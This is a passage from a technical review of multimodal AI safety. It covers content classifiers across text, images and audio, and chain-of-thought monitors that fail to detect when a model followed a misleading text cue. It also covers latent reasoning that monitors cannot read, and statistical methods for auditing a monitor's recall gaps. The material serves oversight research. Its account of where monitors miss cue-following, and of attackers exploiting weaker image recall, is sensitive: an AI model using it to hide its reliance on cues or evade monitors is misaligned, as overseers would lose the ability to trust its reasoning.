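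Automated classifiers produced these labels, and people agreed with them for 86% of texts and 81% of images. A mistake on one half of a pair can turn a matching pair into a mixed one, so the true share of pairs that mix a safe half with an unsafe one could be considerably lower than 38.9%. If the disagreements were all independent labelling errors, about 28% of the pairs that were truly unsafe in both halves would have received mixed labels.

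Still, the separate labels were useful. ShieldCLIP is a version of CLIP that moves the vectors of unsafe inputs towards those of safe ones. When Poppi and colleagues used harmful written queries to search for images with it, the top result was harmful 3.5% of the time. After they retrained it with every generated item labelled unsafe, that figure rose to 14.1%, and the rate of harmful pictures from an image generator that used ShieldCLIP's encoder rose from 3.5% to 6.7%.

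ShieldCLIP changes an encoder and does not classify content, so its results only indirectly support labeling text and images separately. Separate labels are also not enough to catch harm that comes from the two together. "I want to fly" and the rooftop photograph would each correctly receive a "safe" label, so a classifier meant to catch such cases needs a third label for the pair.

### Whether classifiers inherit text dominance

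Guards built on general-purpose multimodal models could inherit those models' tendency to favor text over other inputs. In *CSR-Bench*, adding a false but plausible general rule to questions about pictures reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 62.4% to 45.2%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 46.4% to 29.8%. If a guard's judgment is as easy to sway, a reassuring caption could lead it to allow a harmful picture.

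Safety training might reduce the problem. In *OmniGuard*, it narrowed the gap between text and images from 10.3 points to 2.3. But a guard that judges text and images well separately can still follow the text when they conflict.

A direct test would give the guard the four combinations in the ShieldCLIP table and check whether an unsafe image changes its verdict as reliably as unsafe text does. Zhu and colleagues did not report such a test for *OmniGuard*, and *CSR-Bench* covers only chat models. Classifiers could plausibly inherit text dominance, but this evidence doesn't establish that they do.

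### What the laboratories publish

Most users depend on whatever classifiers a model's developer runs. Models can be less likely to refuse a harmful request in one modality than in another, which makes it more important that the classifiers cover every modality.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate cards for voice models, image generators and a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images. According to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI now tests its voice models on real recordings from users who agreed to share them, as well as on synthetic speech. Testers also tried child-like voices, speaker identification and distorted audio, which a test based only on transcripts would miss.

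During a GPT-Live conversation, automated checks cover both the user's input and the model's output, and can interrupt a reply or end the call. The card does not specify whether these checks process the audio or a transcript, or what their recall is. It is also unclear whether the model received audio or transcripts in the tests on real recordings.

The published comparisons are between new and old voice models. For example, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 for avoiding emotional reliance and its predecessor scored 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. The card does not compare speech with text, so it can't show whether the model responds less safely to a spoken request than to a written one.

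OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how safely the model responds to disallowed requests that combine text and images. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI runs these evaluations without its system-level safeguards, so the scores reflect the model's training, not the classifiers around it.

The image generators have the most clearly described multimodal checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* documentation describes a safety model that checks all the text and images that go into the generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. The second check can catch a harmful picture made from a harmless prompt, which a text filter would miss. For the next version, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a test of the whole safety system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. This test is closer to what users experience, but its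 result combines refusals with the effects of every classifier, so it doesn't show how much any one of them catches.

Classifiers for Anthropic's models have fewer modalities to cover. Claude Fable 5 accepts text and images but produces only text, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, so classifiers don't need to check generated images or speech. Anthropic includes multimodal tasks among its capability tests for Claude Opus 5. These tests measure how well the model uses images, which affects its chance of acting on a harmful one (u), but not how often a monitor would miss that image (m).

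Outside researchers provide some evidence for Google and Meta. The Gemini scores in *CSR-Bench* measure how the chat models respond, while the *OmniGuard* results for Llama Guard 3 Vision measure how a classifier performs on pictures without the conversations it was designed for. None of these figures, including OpenAI's, gives the recall of a deployed classifier separately for text, images and audio.

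## Whether written reasoning reveals which modality drove an answer

Unlike a content classifier, a chain-of-thought monitor might catch a model that ignores a picture and follows a line of text instead. But a chain of thought describes in text a process that may depend on an image. The model may leave out what it saw, or describe the picture carefully and then answer for some other reason. A model with modal aphasia may be unable to describe in words what it can draw.

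### Faithfulness and monitorability

Written reasoning is faithful if it matches what caused the answer, and monitorable if a reader can detect a particular cause from it. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a poisonous mushroom with the caption "edible", and the model calls the mushroom edible because of the caption. Reasoning that discusses only the gills and the cap is unfaithful, but a monitor with access to the photograph might still notice that the description is wrong. If the model instead writes, halfway through three pages of reasoning, that it relied on the caption, the reasoning is faithful, but a monitor could miss that sentence.

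Experiments on text-only models show that written reasoning can become less faithful and still be monitorable. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models to reason in fewer words. They measured faithfulness by how much the reasoning helped other models predict the answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 cases, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. Yet a monitor could usually still detect when a user's opinion or another biasing cue had changed an answer.

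A monitor can also fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade another model's analyses of insecure code. The jury had the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, but graded only 42% of the analyses correctly. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. In another test, a monitor correctly judged in all 22 cases whether a false expert endorsement had changed an answer. But a rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the result is no evidence that the reasoning helped.

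### How early models settle on an answer

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of models that accept images. It tested 18 open models from the Qwen and InternVL families on multiple-choice problems in maths, physics and general science. Twelve were instruction-tuned and six had extra training in multi-step reasoning. After each step of written reasoning, the researchers cut the reasoning short and recorded the probability of each answer.

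Many models favoured their final answer before writing anything or within the first few steps. Later steps mostly strengthened that answer, right or wrong. In one geometry problem, two lines cross and the model has to find the angle opposite a given 50° angle, which is also 50°. Two models with 32 billion parameters treated the angles as adjacent and answered 180 − 50 = 130. The one trained for reasoning had favoured 50° before it began writing, but switched to 130° at the first step and never switched back. A monitor that read only the text would have found a valid rule and correct arithmetic.

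The reasoning can still be useful. The table, calculated from published counts, compares how two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B answered 436 maths problems before and after reasoning. The problems come in two formats, one with the full text alongside the diagram and one with the whole question inside the image.

| Model and problem format | Correct before reasoning | Correct after reasoning | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned |
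|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, text and diagram | 62% | 78% | 59% | 11% |
| Instruction-tuned, image only | 35% | 58% | 52% | 31% |
| Reasoning-trained, text and diagram | 29% | 70% | 60% | 4% |
| Reasoning-trained, image only | 25% | 58% | 49% | 15% |

The reasoning-trained model started near the 25% expected from guessing and gained more than 30 points in both formats, so it clearly needed the written steps. Reasoning was less reliable when the question was inside the image, where both models corrected fewer wrong answers and overturned more right ones. (The paper's discussion describes the opposite trend for instruction-tuned models, which doesn't match the counts for this one.)

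An early answer could come from the image or from the text, so its timing doesn't reveal which modality decided it.

### A misleading line of text beside a picture

Intervening on the input can establish which modality drove an answer, which attention weights can't do. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues took the maths problems in which the whole question was inside the image and added a misleading cue to the text prompt. They used four cues: a claim that a Stanford professor had indicated a particular wrong answer, a user's own guess, a solution obtained by bribing a member of staff, and debugging output that hinted at which answer would earn a reward. The image contained everything needed to solve the problem, so any shift towards the cued answer had to come from the added text.

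They tested two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two reasoning-trained ones, Qwen3-VL-Thinking with 8 and 32 billion. Each model answered every problem ten times with the cue and ten times without it. The researchers kept only the problems that the model usually solved without the cue, then calculated the cue's total effect:

total effect = P(cued answer, with cue) − P(cued answer, without cue)

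In an invented example, a model picks the cued answer in 1 of 10 responses without the cue and 6 of 10 with it. The total effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The cue must therefore have caused at least 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of the cued answers given with the cue present, although nobody can tell which ones.

All the cues except the debugging line consistently shifted the models' answers. The professor's supposed opinion had more influence than the user's.

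A separate model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, then read the reasoning as a monitor. Its score came from a formula that Guan and colleagues had developed for text-only models, and which Lewis-Lim and colleagues set out in full:

score = adjusted hit rate × √(pass rate without cue × pass rate with cue)

The adjusted hit rate is the share of cued answers that the monitor flags, divided by the share that must be due to the cue, and capped at 1. The pass rate without the cue is the share of responses that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged when the model did not see the cue. The pass rate with the cue is the same share when the model saw the cue but gave a different answer.

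Suppose the monitor in the example flags 4 of the 6 cued answers. Its adjusted hit rate is 0.67/0.83 = 0.8. If it also wrongly flags 1 of the 10 responses without the cue, and none of the 4 that had the cue but didn't follow it, its score is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 1) = 0.76. A perfect monitor scores 1. Random guessing scores 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25 if every cued answer is due to the cue, and a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

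### Why fluent reasoning was harder to judge

In hint detection, the monitor received the cue and judged whether it had influenced the answer. In modality attribution, a separate task, the monitor received no information about the cue and judged whether the model had used the image to reach its answer.

Whether hint detection or modality attribution was easier depended on the type of model. The instruction-tuned models often didn't mention the cue, so hint detection worked poorly, but their short reasoning tended to contain obvious inconsistencies that helped the monitor with modality attribution. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, wrote that this wasn't among the options, and chose the cued answer of 90° without explanation. The monitor found no sign of the cue's influence in hint detection, but in modality attribution it correctly judged that the image had not produced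 the answer.

The reasoning-trained models mentioned the cue more often, which made hint detection easier. But they also discussed the image at length and fluently, and the monitor often misidentified this discussion as the basis of the answer. For example, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly derived a length of 2√3 from a diagram and checked it by another method, then chose 6 because the professor had supposedly said so. The monitor caught this in hint detection, but in modality attribution it attributed the answer to the image.

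Sánchez Villegas and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning can hide over-reliance on text. In this example, though, the model had stated why it changed its answer. The monitor was also instructed to count an answer as not using the image if it contradicted the model's own observations, as this one did. The monitor had the information it needed but misjudged it, much like the jury that graded the code analyses. Better monitors could fix this kind of failure, but not one in which the model never mentions the cue.

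Other monitors did no better at modality attribution. InternVL3-38B detected hints about as well as the original monitor but was worse at modality attribution for every model. GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same as the original monitor in a smaller check that used one type of cue and one model of each kind. The researchers take this as a sign that the difficulty isn't simply due to the monitor being too weak. These results are limited evidence about the best current monitors, because GPT-5.4-mini is a small model from an earlier generation.

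Hint detection is also easier than the task most operators face. The models usually solved these problems without help, so the cue probably caused any wrong answer that matched it. A monitor given the cue could compare it with the final answer without reading the reasoning. In ordinary use, an operator rarely knows in advance which piece of text might mislead a model, so modality attribution is the more realistic test.

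Putting the cue in the image usually made little difference to its influence or to the monitor's scores. The exception was the debugging line. As text, it had a positive effect in fewer than 10% of cases for most models, too few to score the monitor reliably, but it influenced answers when it appeared in the image. A more explicit version influenced answers in both places. Subtle cues may therefore be more effective in images, but the evidence comes from only a few variants of one cue.

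Asking whether a model relied on the image or the text is also less useful when the image contains text. A model that follows words printed in a picture has relied on the image in one sense, but not on the diagram it was supposed to interpret. A monitor would need to identify which part of the image influenced the answer.

The experiment covers only multiple-choice maths problems and open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and it measures errors rather than harmful acts. A model can copy an answer from a cue without writing any working. Korbak and colleagues argue that monitoring works best when a model needs to write its reasoning down, so a harmful task that requires many steps might leave more evidence. The scores therefore can't serve as estimates of m, the chance that a monitor misses harmful content that the model acts on.

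### Correct answers and grounded reasoning

A monitor might also check whether each statement about a picture is true. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, call this visual faithfulness. They split written reasoning into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions. A judge model then marks each perception step as faithful or unfaithful to the image:

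unfaithful perception rate = unfaithful perception steps / all perception steps

The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed closely with people about which steps were perception (a correlation of 0.93) and less closely about which were faithful (0.69).

Correct answers often followed false descriptions, and accurate descriptions sometimes led to wrong answers. To reduce the false descriptions, Uppaal and colleagues used a second model to find the first unfaithful step, then had the original model rewrite that step and continue from there. On MMVP, a test of visual perception, this cut a 7-billion-parameter model's unfaithful perception rate from 8.4% to 1.7% and raised its accuracy from 35.0% to 39.7%. When a weaker model found the errors, the unfaithful perception rate still fell to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%, below the original 35.0%.

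A model can describe an image accurately without basing its answer on it. The model that followed the professor had described its diagram correctly, so it could have scored well on this measure.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, came closer to testing the cause. They studied DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, models that zoom in on parts of a picture and add the crops to their reasoning. They replaced the crops with the wrong parts of the picture, and separately inserted mistakes into the written reasoning. On V\* Bench, a test of finding small details in large images, the written mistakes lowered accuracy by 13.1 points for DeepEyes and 8.2 for Pixel-Reasoner. The wrong crops lowered it by only about 1.1 and 1.6 points, and neither drop was statistically significant.

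The crops had little influence, even though they looked like evidence. In the unaltered reasoning, a judge model found the crops relevant to the answer in only 50% of cases for DeepEyes and 26% for Pixel-Reasoner. Liu and colleagues blame training that rewarded the models for including crops, whether or not they were useful. When the researchers rewarded small crops that contained enough information to answer the question, relevance rose to 61%, and wrong crops lowered accuracy by 3.7 points.

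The comparison doesn't show that the models ignored the picture altogether. They still had the original image, so they could get the right answer from it despite a bad crop. A mistake in the text could also contradict the right answer, which makes it a harsher test than an irrelevant crop.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to remove one object from each of several thousand pictures and measured how much the answer probabilities of eight open models shifted. If removing a backpack shifts the probabilities a lot, a faithful explanation should mention the backpack. The models' reasoning sometimes omitted objects whose removal had a large effect and mentioned objects whose removal had little. Explanations written after the answer matched these effects more closely than reasoning written before it.

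A simpler pass-or-fail version of this test can be misleading. It counts a failure only when the model's top answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the object. Suppose 5 answers in 100 change and none of their explanations mention the object. The model still scores 95%, because the unchanged answers all count as passes. A more useful figure is the share of changed answers whose explanations mention the object, which here is zero.

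### Reasoning through generated images

Some systems reason partly by making pictures, so a monitor that reads only text would miss some of the steps. In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) had models describe a helpful picture, generate it and then answer using both the original and the new image. In one example, the generated picture showed a large white stool in place of a small blue one. The written request can be sensible even when the picture contains an error like this.

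Generated pictures usually made the answers worse. Average accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points across 13 combinations of model and image generator. Comparing answers to the same written request with and without the picture isolated the picture's effect. On V\* Bench, adding the picture lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 60.2% to 49.7%, with 28 new errors and 8 corrections. Unlike the crops, these pictures clearly influenced the answers. Adding the picture had no clear effect on two other tests, including one on charts.

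Yu and colleagues also inspected a small sample of failures and traced 66% to a bad request, 28% to a faulty picture and 6% to the final step. A text monitor could in principle catch many of the bad requests, but it would need access to the pictures to catch the faulty ones. For now, models may rarely reason with generated pictures unless a developer forces them to. When Qwen3-VL could choose whether to generate a picture, it did so for only 2% to 12% of questions.

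### Reasoning in unreadable internal states

An image monitor can at least inspect a generated picture. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its hidden states back into itself without turning them into words or pictures, so a person has nothing to read. Some researchers train models to use these states as a kind of visual imagination.

So far, the latent states seem to have very little effect on the answer. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) replaced them with zeros, random noise or states from an unrelated picture, or skipped them. For each of four models on two visual tests, at least one of these changes kept accuracy within two percentage points of the original. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) also reports that such states vary little with the input and hardly affect the answer.

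This could change with training. Viveiros and colleagues trained a model on puzzles about rotating shapes. The hidden states carried information that was hard to get from the original picture. The model scored 86% when given the correct states and 33% with the states it produced itself, while guessing would score 25%. It had learned to rely on hidden visual states but could not yet produce good ones. If later models can do both, a chain-of-thought monitor will miss part of their visual reasoning.

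A probe might still detect which modality drove an answer when the written reasoning does not reveal it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared written and latent reasoning in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Monitors had to detect when a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer to a written maths problem or common-sense question. Probes that read the model's internal activity at the answer were the most consistently effective monitors, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. The study did not test images.

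The task mattered more than the form of reasoning. When a model that wrote out its reasoning relied on the hint in a maths problem, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it did not. The same kind of inconsistency exposed Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it calculated 55° but answered 90°. Common-sense questions led to fewer contradictions because the model could usually write a plausible argument for the hinted answer. Questions about photographs may often resemble common-sense questions, since many descriptions of a scene can support the same conclusion.

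The probes were also less reliable on unfamiliar common-sense questions. For the two types of latent-reasoning model, they scored AUCs of 0.87 and 0.85 on a new set of maths problems, but 0.74 and 0.53 on a new set of common-sense questions (0.5 is chance). Ferreira and colleagues had fine-tuned the models to follow hints, so the signal may be weaker in a model that learns to follow them without that training. Probes for visual reasoning might also need their own thresholds, as refusal directions do when the input is a picture.

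## How to test a system for gaps between modalities

An assistant that handles images worse than text may not have learned to interpret images well, or it may not fully use what it learned. Its monitor may also miss things that the model can detect. An auditor needs a separate test for each of these problems, because a system can pass one test and fail another.

### Comparing encoders

An auditor can check whether joint training left a modality badly learned by training a second encoder of the same design on that modality alone. The auditor then freezes both encoders, trains the same kind of simple classifier on each one's output, and compares the classifiers' accuracy class by class. Huang and colleagues used a test of this kind to find the missing "fabric" and "business" features, which average accuracy could have hidden.

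If a simple classifier does much better with features from the separately trained encoder than with those from the jointly trained one, joint training probably left the model without useful features. If it does badly with both, the more likely cause is something the encoders share, such as poor training data. A good score for the joint encoder shows that the features exist, but not that the rest of the model uses them. A bad score isn't conclusive either, since a simple classifier can miss information that a more flexible one would recover.

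This test requires the training data and enough computing power to train another encoder, so usually only the developer can run it. It is tempting to skip the second encoder and blank out the other input in the finished model instead. Li and colleagues did this to calculate accuracy within their joint models. For sound and pictures, their formula is

audio's part = ½ [output(both) − output(pictures only) + output(audio only)]

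On the CREMA-D recordings of actors, one of their balanced models identified 76.5% of emotions from "audio's part", compared with 61.3% for a network trained on audio alone. Joint training may have improved the audio features, but it seems more likely that output(both) brought in information from the pictures. A score like this depends on both the quality of a modality's features and how the model combines them, so it can't replace the encoder comparison.

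### Removing, swapping and contradicting inputs

An auditor can test whether a model uses an input by changing that input and checking what happens to the answer. Replacing the picture with a blank image shows whether the picture matters at all. Swapping in a picture from another question is often a fairer test, because blank images are unusual and may affect the answer for that reason alone. Adding a false caption, or otherwise contradicting the picture, shows which input the model follows when the two disagree.

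*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on questions about music videos with the sound removed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | VITA-1.5, with sound | VITA-1.5, without | Qwen2.5-Omni, with sound | Qwen2.5-Omni, without |
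|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly about the sound | 51.6 | 25.4 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| Mainly about the picture | 77.5 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 77.0 |
| Designed to need both | 57.8 | 56.2 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

Both models can use sound, since removing it lowered their scores by 26 and 13 points on the questions about sound. But on the questions that supposedly need both inputs, their scores fell by only 1.6 and 4 points. Either the models neglected the sound there, or many of the questions could be answered from the video and the wording. An auditor could find out which by having people answer the same questions from the silent videos.

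Accuracy can also mislead when a test removes one modality. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) describes LXMERT, an older model that answers 72.5% of questions about pictures correctly. It scored 31% without the picture and 8% without the question. The gap between those two scores reflects the task more than it reflects heavy reliance on text, because no model can answer a question it hasn't received.

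They also point out that measuring the drop in accuracy misses inputs that led the model to a wrong answer. If the model is wrong with or without the picture, accuracy doesn't change, even if the picture determined which wrong answer it gave. Matching tasks have a similar problem. A model that correctly reports a mismatch between a picture of a dog and a caption about a cat will probably still report a mismatch after the auditor deletes the picture, so the picture appears to have contributed nothing. Auditors can avoid much of this by recording changes in the probability of each answer, not just whether the answer was right.

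### Dividing the credit between inputs

Shapley values put these changes in probability on a common scale. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. An input's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the output, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.10 with neither input, 0.60 with the text alone, 0.20 with the picture alone and 0.90 with both. The text could arrive first or second, and so could the picture:

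- text = ½ [(0.60 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.20)] = 0.60
- picture = ½ [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.60)] = 0.20

The values add up to 0.80, which is the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90. The text's share is 0.60/0.80, or 75%.

MM-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank's method, applies the same idea to every word and image patch separately. With 40 words and patches, there are over a trillion combinations, so it samples about 81 of them. It then adds up the absolute values of the contributions from each modality, so evidence against an answer also counts as using that modality. If one patch adds 0.2 and another subtracts 0.2, the picture's contribution is 0.4, although removing the whole picture might change nothing.

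By this measure, LXMERT was balanced on questions about pictures, with a text share of 51.5%. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) extended the method to newer models that write their answers word by word, and found text shares of 85% to 97% for four open models with 7 billion parameters.

Such a high share doesn't prove neglect, because the text includes the question and the model can do little without it. There is no correct share to aim for. Comparing the same model on the same items under different conditions is more informative. Parcalabescu and Frank compared answers with explanations and found that the text share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower when the models explained themselves. An explanation can therefore suggest that the picture mattered more to the answer than it did, which is another reason not to infer use from written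 reasoning alone. Attention statistics such as the Modality Dominance Index are no substitute for these comparisons either, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Shared and combined information

Shapley values can't distinguish inputs that carry the same information from inputs that are informative only in combination. For example, a guard model might have to decide whether posts are harmful, when half of them are. In one set of posts, the text and the picture each reveal the answer. The other set is the earlier medical example, which pairs "keep taking this" or "stop taking this" with a picture of insulin or bleach, so only the combination reveals the answer. The table shows the probability that a perfect guard assigns to the correct verdict.

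| Posts | Neither input | Text only | Picture only | Both | Shapley value of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and picture repeat each other | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Only the combination is informative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The Shapley values are identical, but a guard that neglects pictures would get every post right in the first set and only half of them right in the second.

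Partial information decomposition (PID) separates these cases. It uses the same four parts as Ma and Narayanan's analysis of paired data. In the notation of *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), where V is the visual input, L the language input and Y the answer, it is

I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

The left side is the mutual information, or how much the inputs reduce uncertainty about the answer. R is the information that each input supplies on its own, U_V and U_L are the information that only one input supplies, and S is the synergy, or the information available only from the two inputs together. The repeated posts have R = 1 bit and the medical posts have S = 1 bit. The other terms are zero in both cases.

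An auditor can estimate the total information and the information from each input alone, which is R + U_V for the picture and R + U_L for the text. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so PID needs an extra rule to calculate the parts. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) uses a rule that finds the smallest total consistent with how each input relates to the answer on its own. Anything above that minimum counts as synergy.

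They applied PID to 26 open models by running each with both inputs, then with either the text or the image replaced by random noise of a typical size. On two general tests, models with more synergy tended to lose more accuracy when the image was missing, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 (1 would mean exactly the same order). On two tests that depended more on background knowledge, the correlations were only 0.46 and 0.40. PID therefore agrees reasonably well with a simple removal test in some settings, but an auditor shouldn't treat it as a replacement.

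Fang and colleagues adapted partial information decomposition (PID) to video and sound by holding the question fixed. On the questions designed to need both video and sound, synergy made up only 10% to 13% of the information the models used. In Qwen2.5-Omni, information from sound alone made up about 27%, yet removing the sound lowered accuracy by only 4 points. These figures are compatible because PID is calculated from the model's answers, whether or not they are correct, so sound can change many answers without improving many of them.

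Xiu and colleagues note that PID needs a fixed list of possible answers and that its results are correlations, which do not prove cause. A guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" would meet the requirement for fixed answers, but both studies tested question-answering models rather than guards.

### Giving a monitor the same content in every form

An auditor needs a separate test for modalities that the model can read but its overseers can't. The auditor can present the same harmful requests as text, images and audio, and compare the monitor's recall in each form. The test also needs harmless requests in the same forms, so that a monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

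*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides a suitable collection of 972 harmful requests, each in 24 forms. It tests how models respond to these requests, but the same items could also be used to test how well monitors detect harm.

Zhu and colleagues came closer to a matched test of a monitor, because their read-aloud prompts came from a written benchmark, WildGuardMix. Their larger *OmniGuard* model had a higher F1 on the spoken version than on the written one (87.8 against 78.6) but lower accuracy (89.2% against 92.4%). Both results are possible only if at least 39% of the spoken items and at most 22% of the written ones were harmful. The two versions evidently had different mixes of harmful and harmless items, and F1 tends to rise with the share of harmful items. Recall and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items that a monitor flags) don't depend on the mix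 in this way.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has 300 harmful requests, each as text and as an image, and has set the monitor to flag 1% of harmless items in both forms. The results, which are invented, look like this:

| | Caught as an image | Missed as an image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught as text | 240 | 45 | 285 |
| Missed as text | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 246 | 54 | 300 |

Recall is 285/300 = 95% for text and 246/300 = 82% for images, so the recall gap is 13 percentage points.

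Could this be luck? The 240 items that the monitor caught in both forms and the 9 that it missed in both don't help to answer that, because the form made no difference to them. The evidence is in the other 51. If the monitor were equally good at text and images, these would split about evenly, like coin tosses, but the split was 45 to 6. McNemar's test measures how far this is from an even split:

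(45 − 6)² / (45 + 6) = 1,521 / 51 ≈ 29.8

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 29.8 or more less than once in ten million tests, so the gap is almost certainly real for requests like these. Its size is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 17 points. The auditor can then repeat the calculation for text and audio.

A perfect result also leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the monitor catches all 300 images. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 1%. At that rate, the monitor would miss 10,000 of every million harmful images. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 images without a miss. These calculations assume that the items are independent, so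 they don't apply to 300 versions of the same ten requests.

### Setting the thresholds

The example assumes a separate threshold for each form, but many operators may set one threshold on text and use it for everything. Images can then score too high or too low as a group, as with refusal probes before re-centring. Suppose the text threshold catches only 60% of harmful images, and an image threshold with the same false-positive rate as text catches 82%. Then 22 points of the original 35-point gap between text and images came from the threshold, and an operator can easily remove them by setting a separate one for images. The other 13 points remain because the monitor is worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless content in images than in text, so fixing them probably requires more training or a better encoder.

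An auditor should report both figures. Users are exposed to the 60%, whatever the monitor could achieve with better settings.

Setting the thresholds takes many harmless items, because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. If a monitor flags 3 of 300 harmless images, its measured false-positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Using several thousand harmless items in each form makes the comparison much more reliable.

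### When conversion changes the content

A matched test is reliable only to the extent that its versions convey the same content. Pan and colleagues used an image generator for some of their pictures and had two AI models check whether each one still showed the harmful idea. On the first attempt, 80.6% of images and 73.5% of videos passed. The generator most often failed by leaving out an object, but it also replaced objects with related ones or drew abstract ideas ambiguously. After another attempt, people still had to review 96 of the 1,944 images and videos.

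If an auditor skips this step, some of the images counted as harmful will be harmless, and a monitor that correctly passes them will be wrongly scored as missing them. In the worked example, 39 such images would be enough to produce the entire 13-point gap.

Printing a written request as words in a picture or reading it aloud with a synthetic voice largely preserves its meaning. But these forms mostly test whether a monitor can read or transcribe, so an auditor also needs some harmful photographs and recordings that have no exact written equivalent, even though their results can't go into a matched comparison.

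When text accompanies the images, the monitor may also be able to identify harmful items from the text alone. The text should be the same for harmful and harmless items, and the auditor should run the monitor on only the text to confirm that the monitor does no better than chance.

Parcalabescu and Frank's 2024 results show how much the captions' wording can contribute to a model's score. BakLLaVA chose the correct caption over an altered one 83% of the time when shown both. But when it was shown one caption at a time and asked whether the caption matched the picture, it rejected every caption, including the correct ones. The researchers suspect that models do well on the easier comparison test partly by picking the more plausible sentence.

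### Reading recall alongside understanding

A recall gap matters only for content that the model can act on, as the exposure formula implies. Suppose the model in the worked example can act on all 300 texts, but on only 10 of the 54 images that the monitor missed. Then 3% of the images both escape the monitor and take effect, compared with 5% of the texts, even though the monitor's recall is 13 points lower for images.

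Pan and colleagues measured understanding by asking each model a separate, harmless question about what the input contained. They then calculated how often the model gave harmful answers to the inputs it had described correctly. Without this step, a model that can't make out a recording would look safe.

An auditor can do the same for a monitor's misses. The items that a model understands as audio may be simpler than those it understands as text, so the auditor should compare only items that the model understood in every form. A model may also act on an input that it can't describe, so the auditor should check whether the input changes what the model does. Probes can mislead in the opposite direction, by finding information that the model never uses.

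### Averages that hide a weak form

If 95% of harmful requests arrive as text, the monitor in the worked example has an overall recall of 94.4%, barely below its 95% for text. An operator who tracked only the overall figure would probably never notice the lower recall on images, but an attacker could exploit it by sending only images.

Averaging over every kind of image or audio can be just as misleading. Pan and colleagues gave each model a safety score from 0 to 1 that rewards avoiding harmful answers and, to a lesser extent, refusing. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.78 over all 24 forms of request but scored 0.60 on generated images combined with noisy speech, where it gave harmful answers to 28% of the requests it understood. VITA-1.5 averaged 0.90 when the request came in a single modality, but 0.35 when the harmful words appeared in a picture with a written instruction beside it. Eight of the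 11 models scored below 0.50 on at least one form.

The auditor also has to repeat the test after any fix. When Pan and colleagues trained the open model MiniCPM-o on a safety dataset of images and text, its score for harmful words in a picture rose from 0.29 to 0.78, but its score for the same kind of picture with speech added rose only from 0.28 to 0.65. A developer who retested only the form that originally failed would have overestimated how much the training helped.
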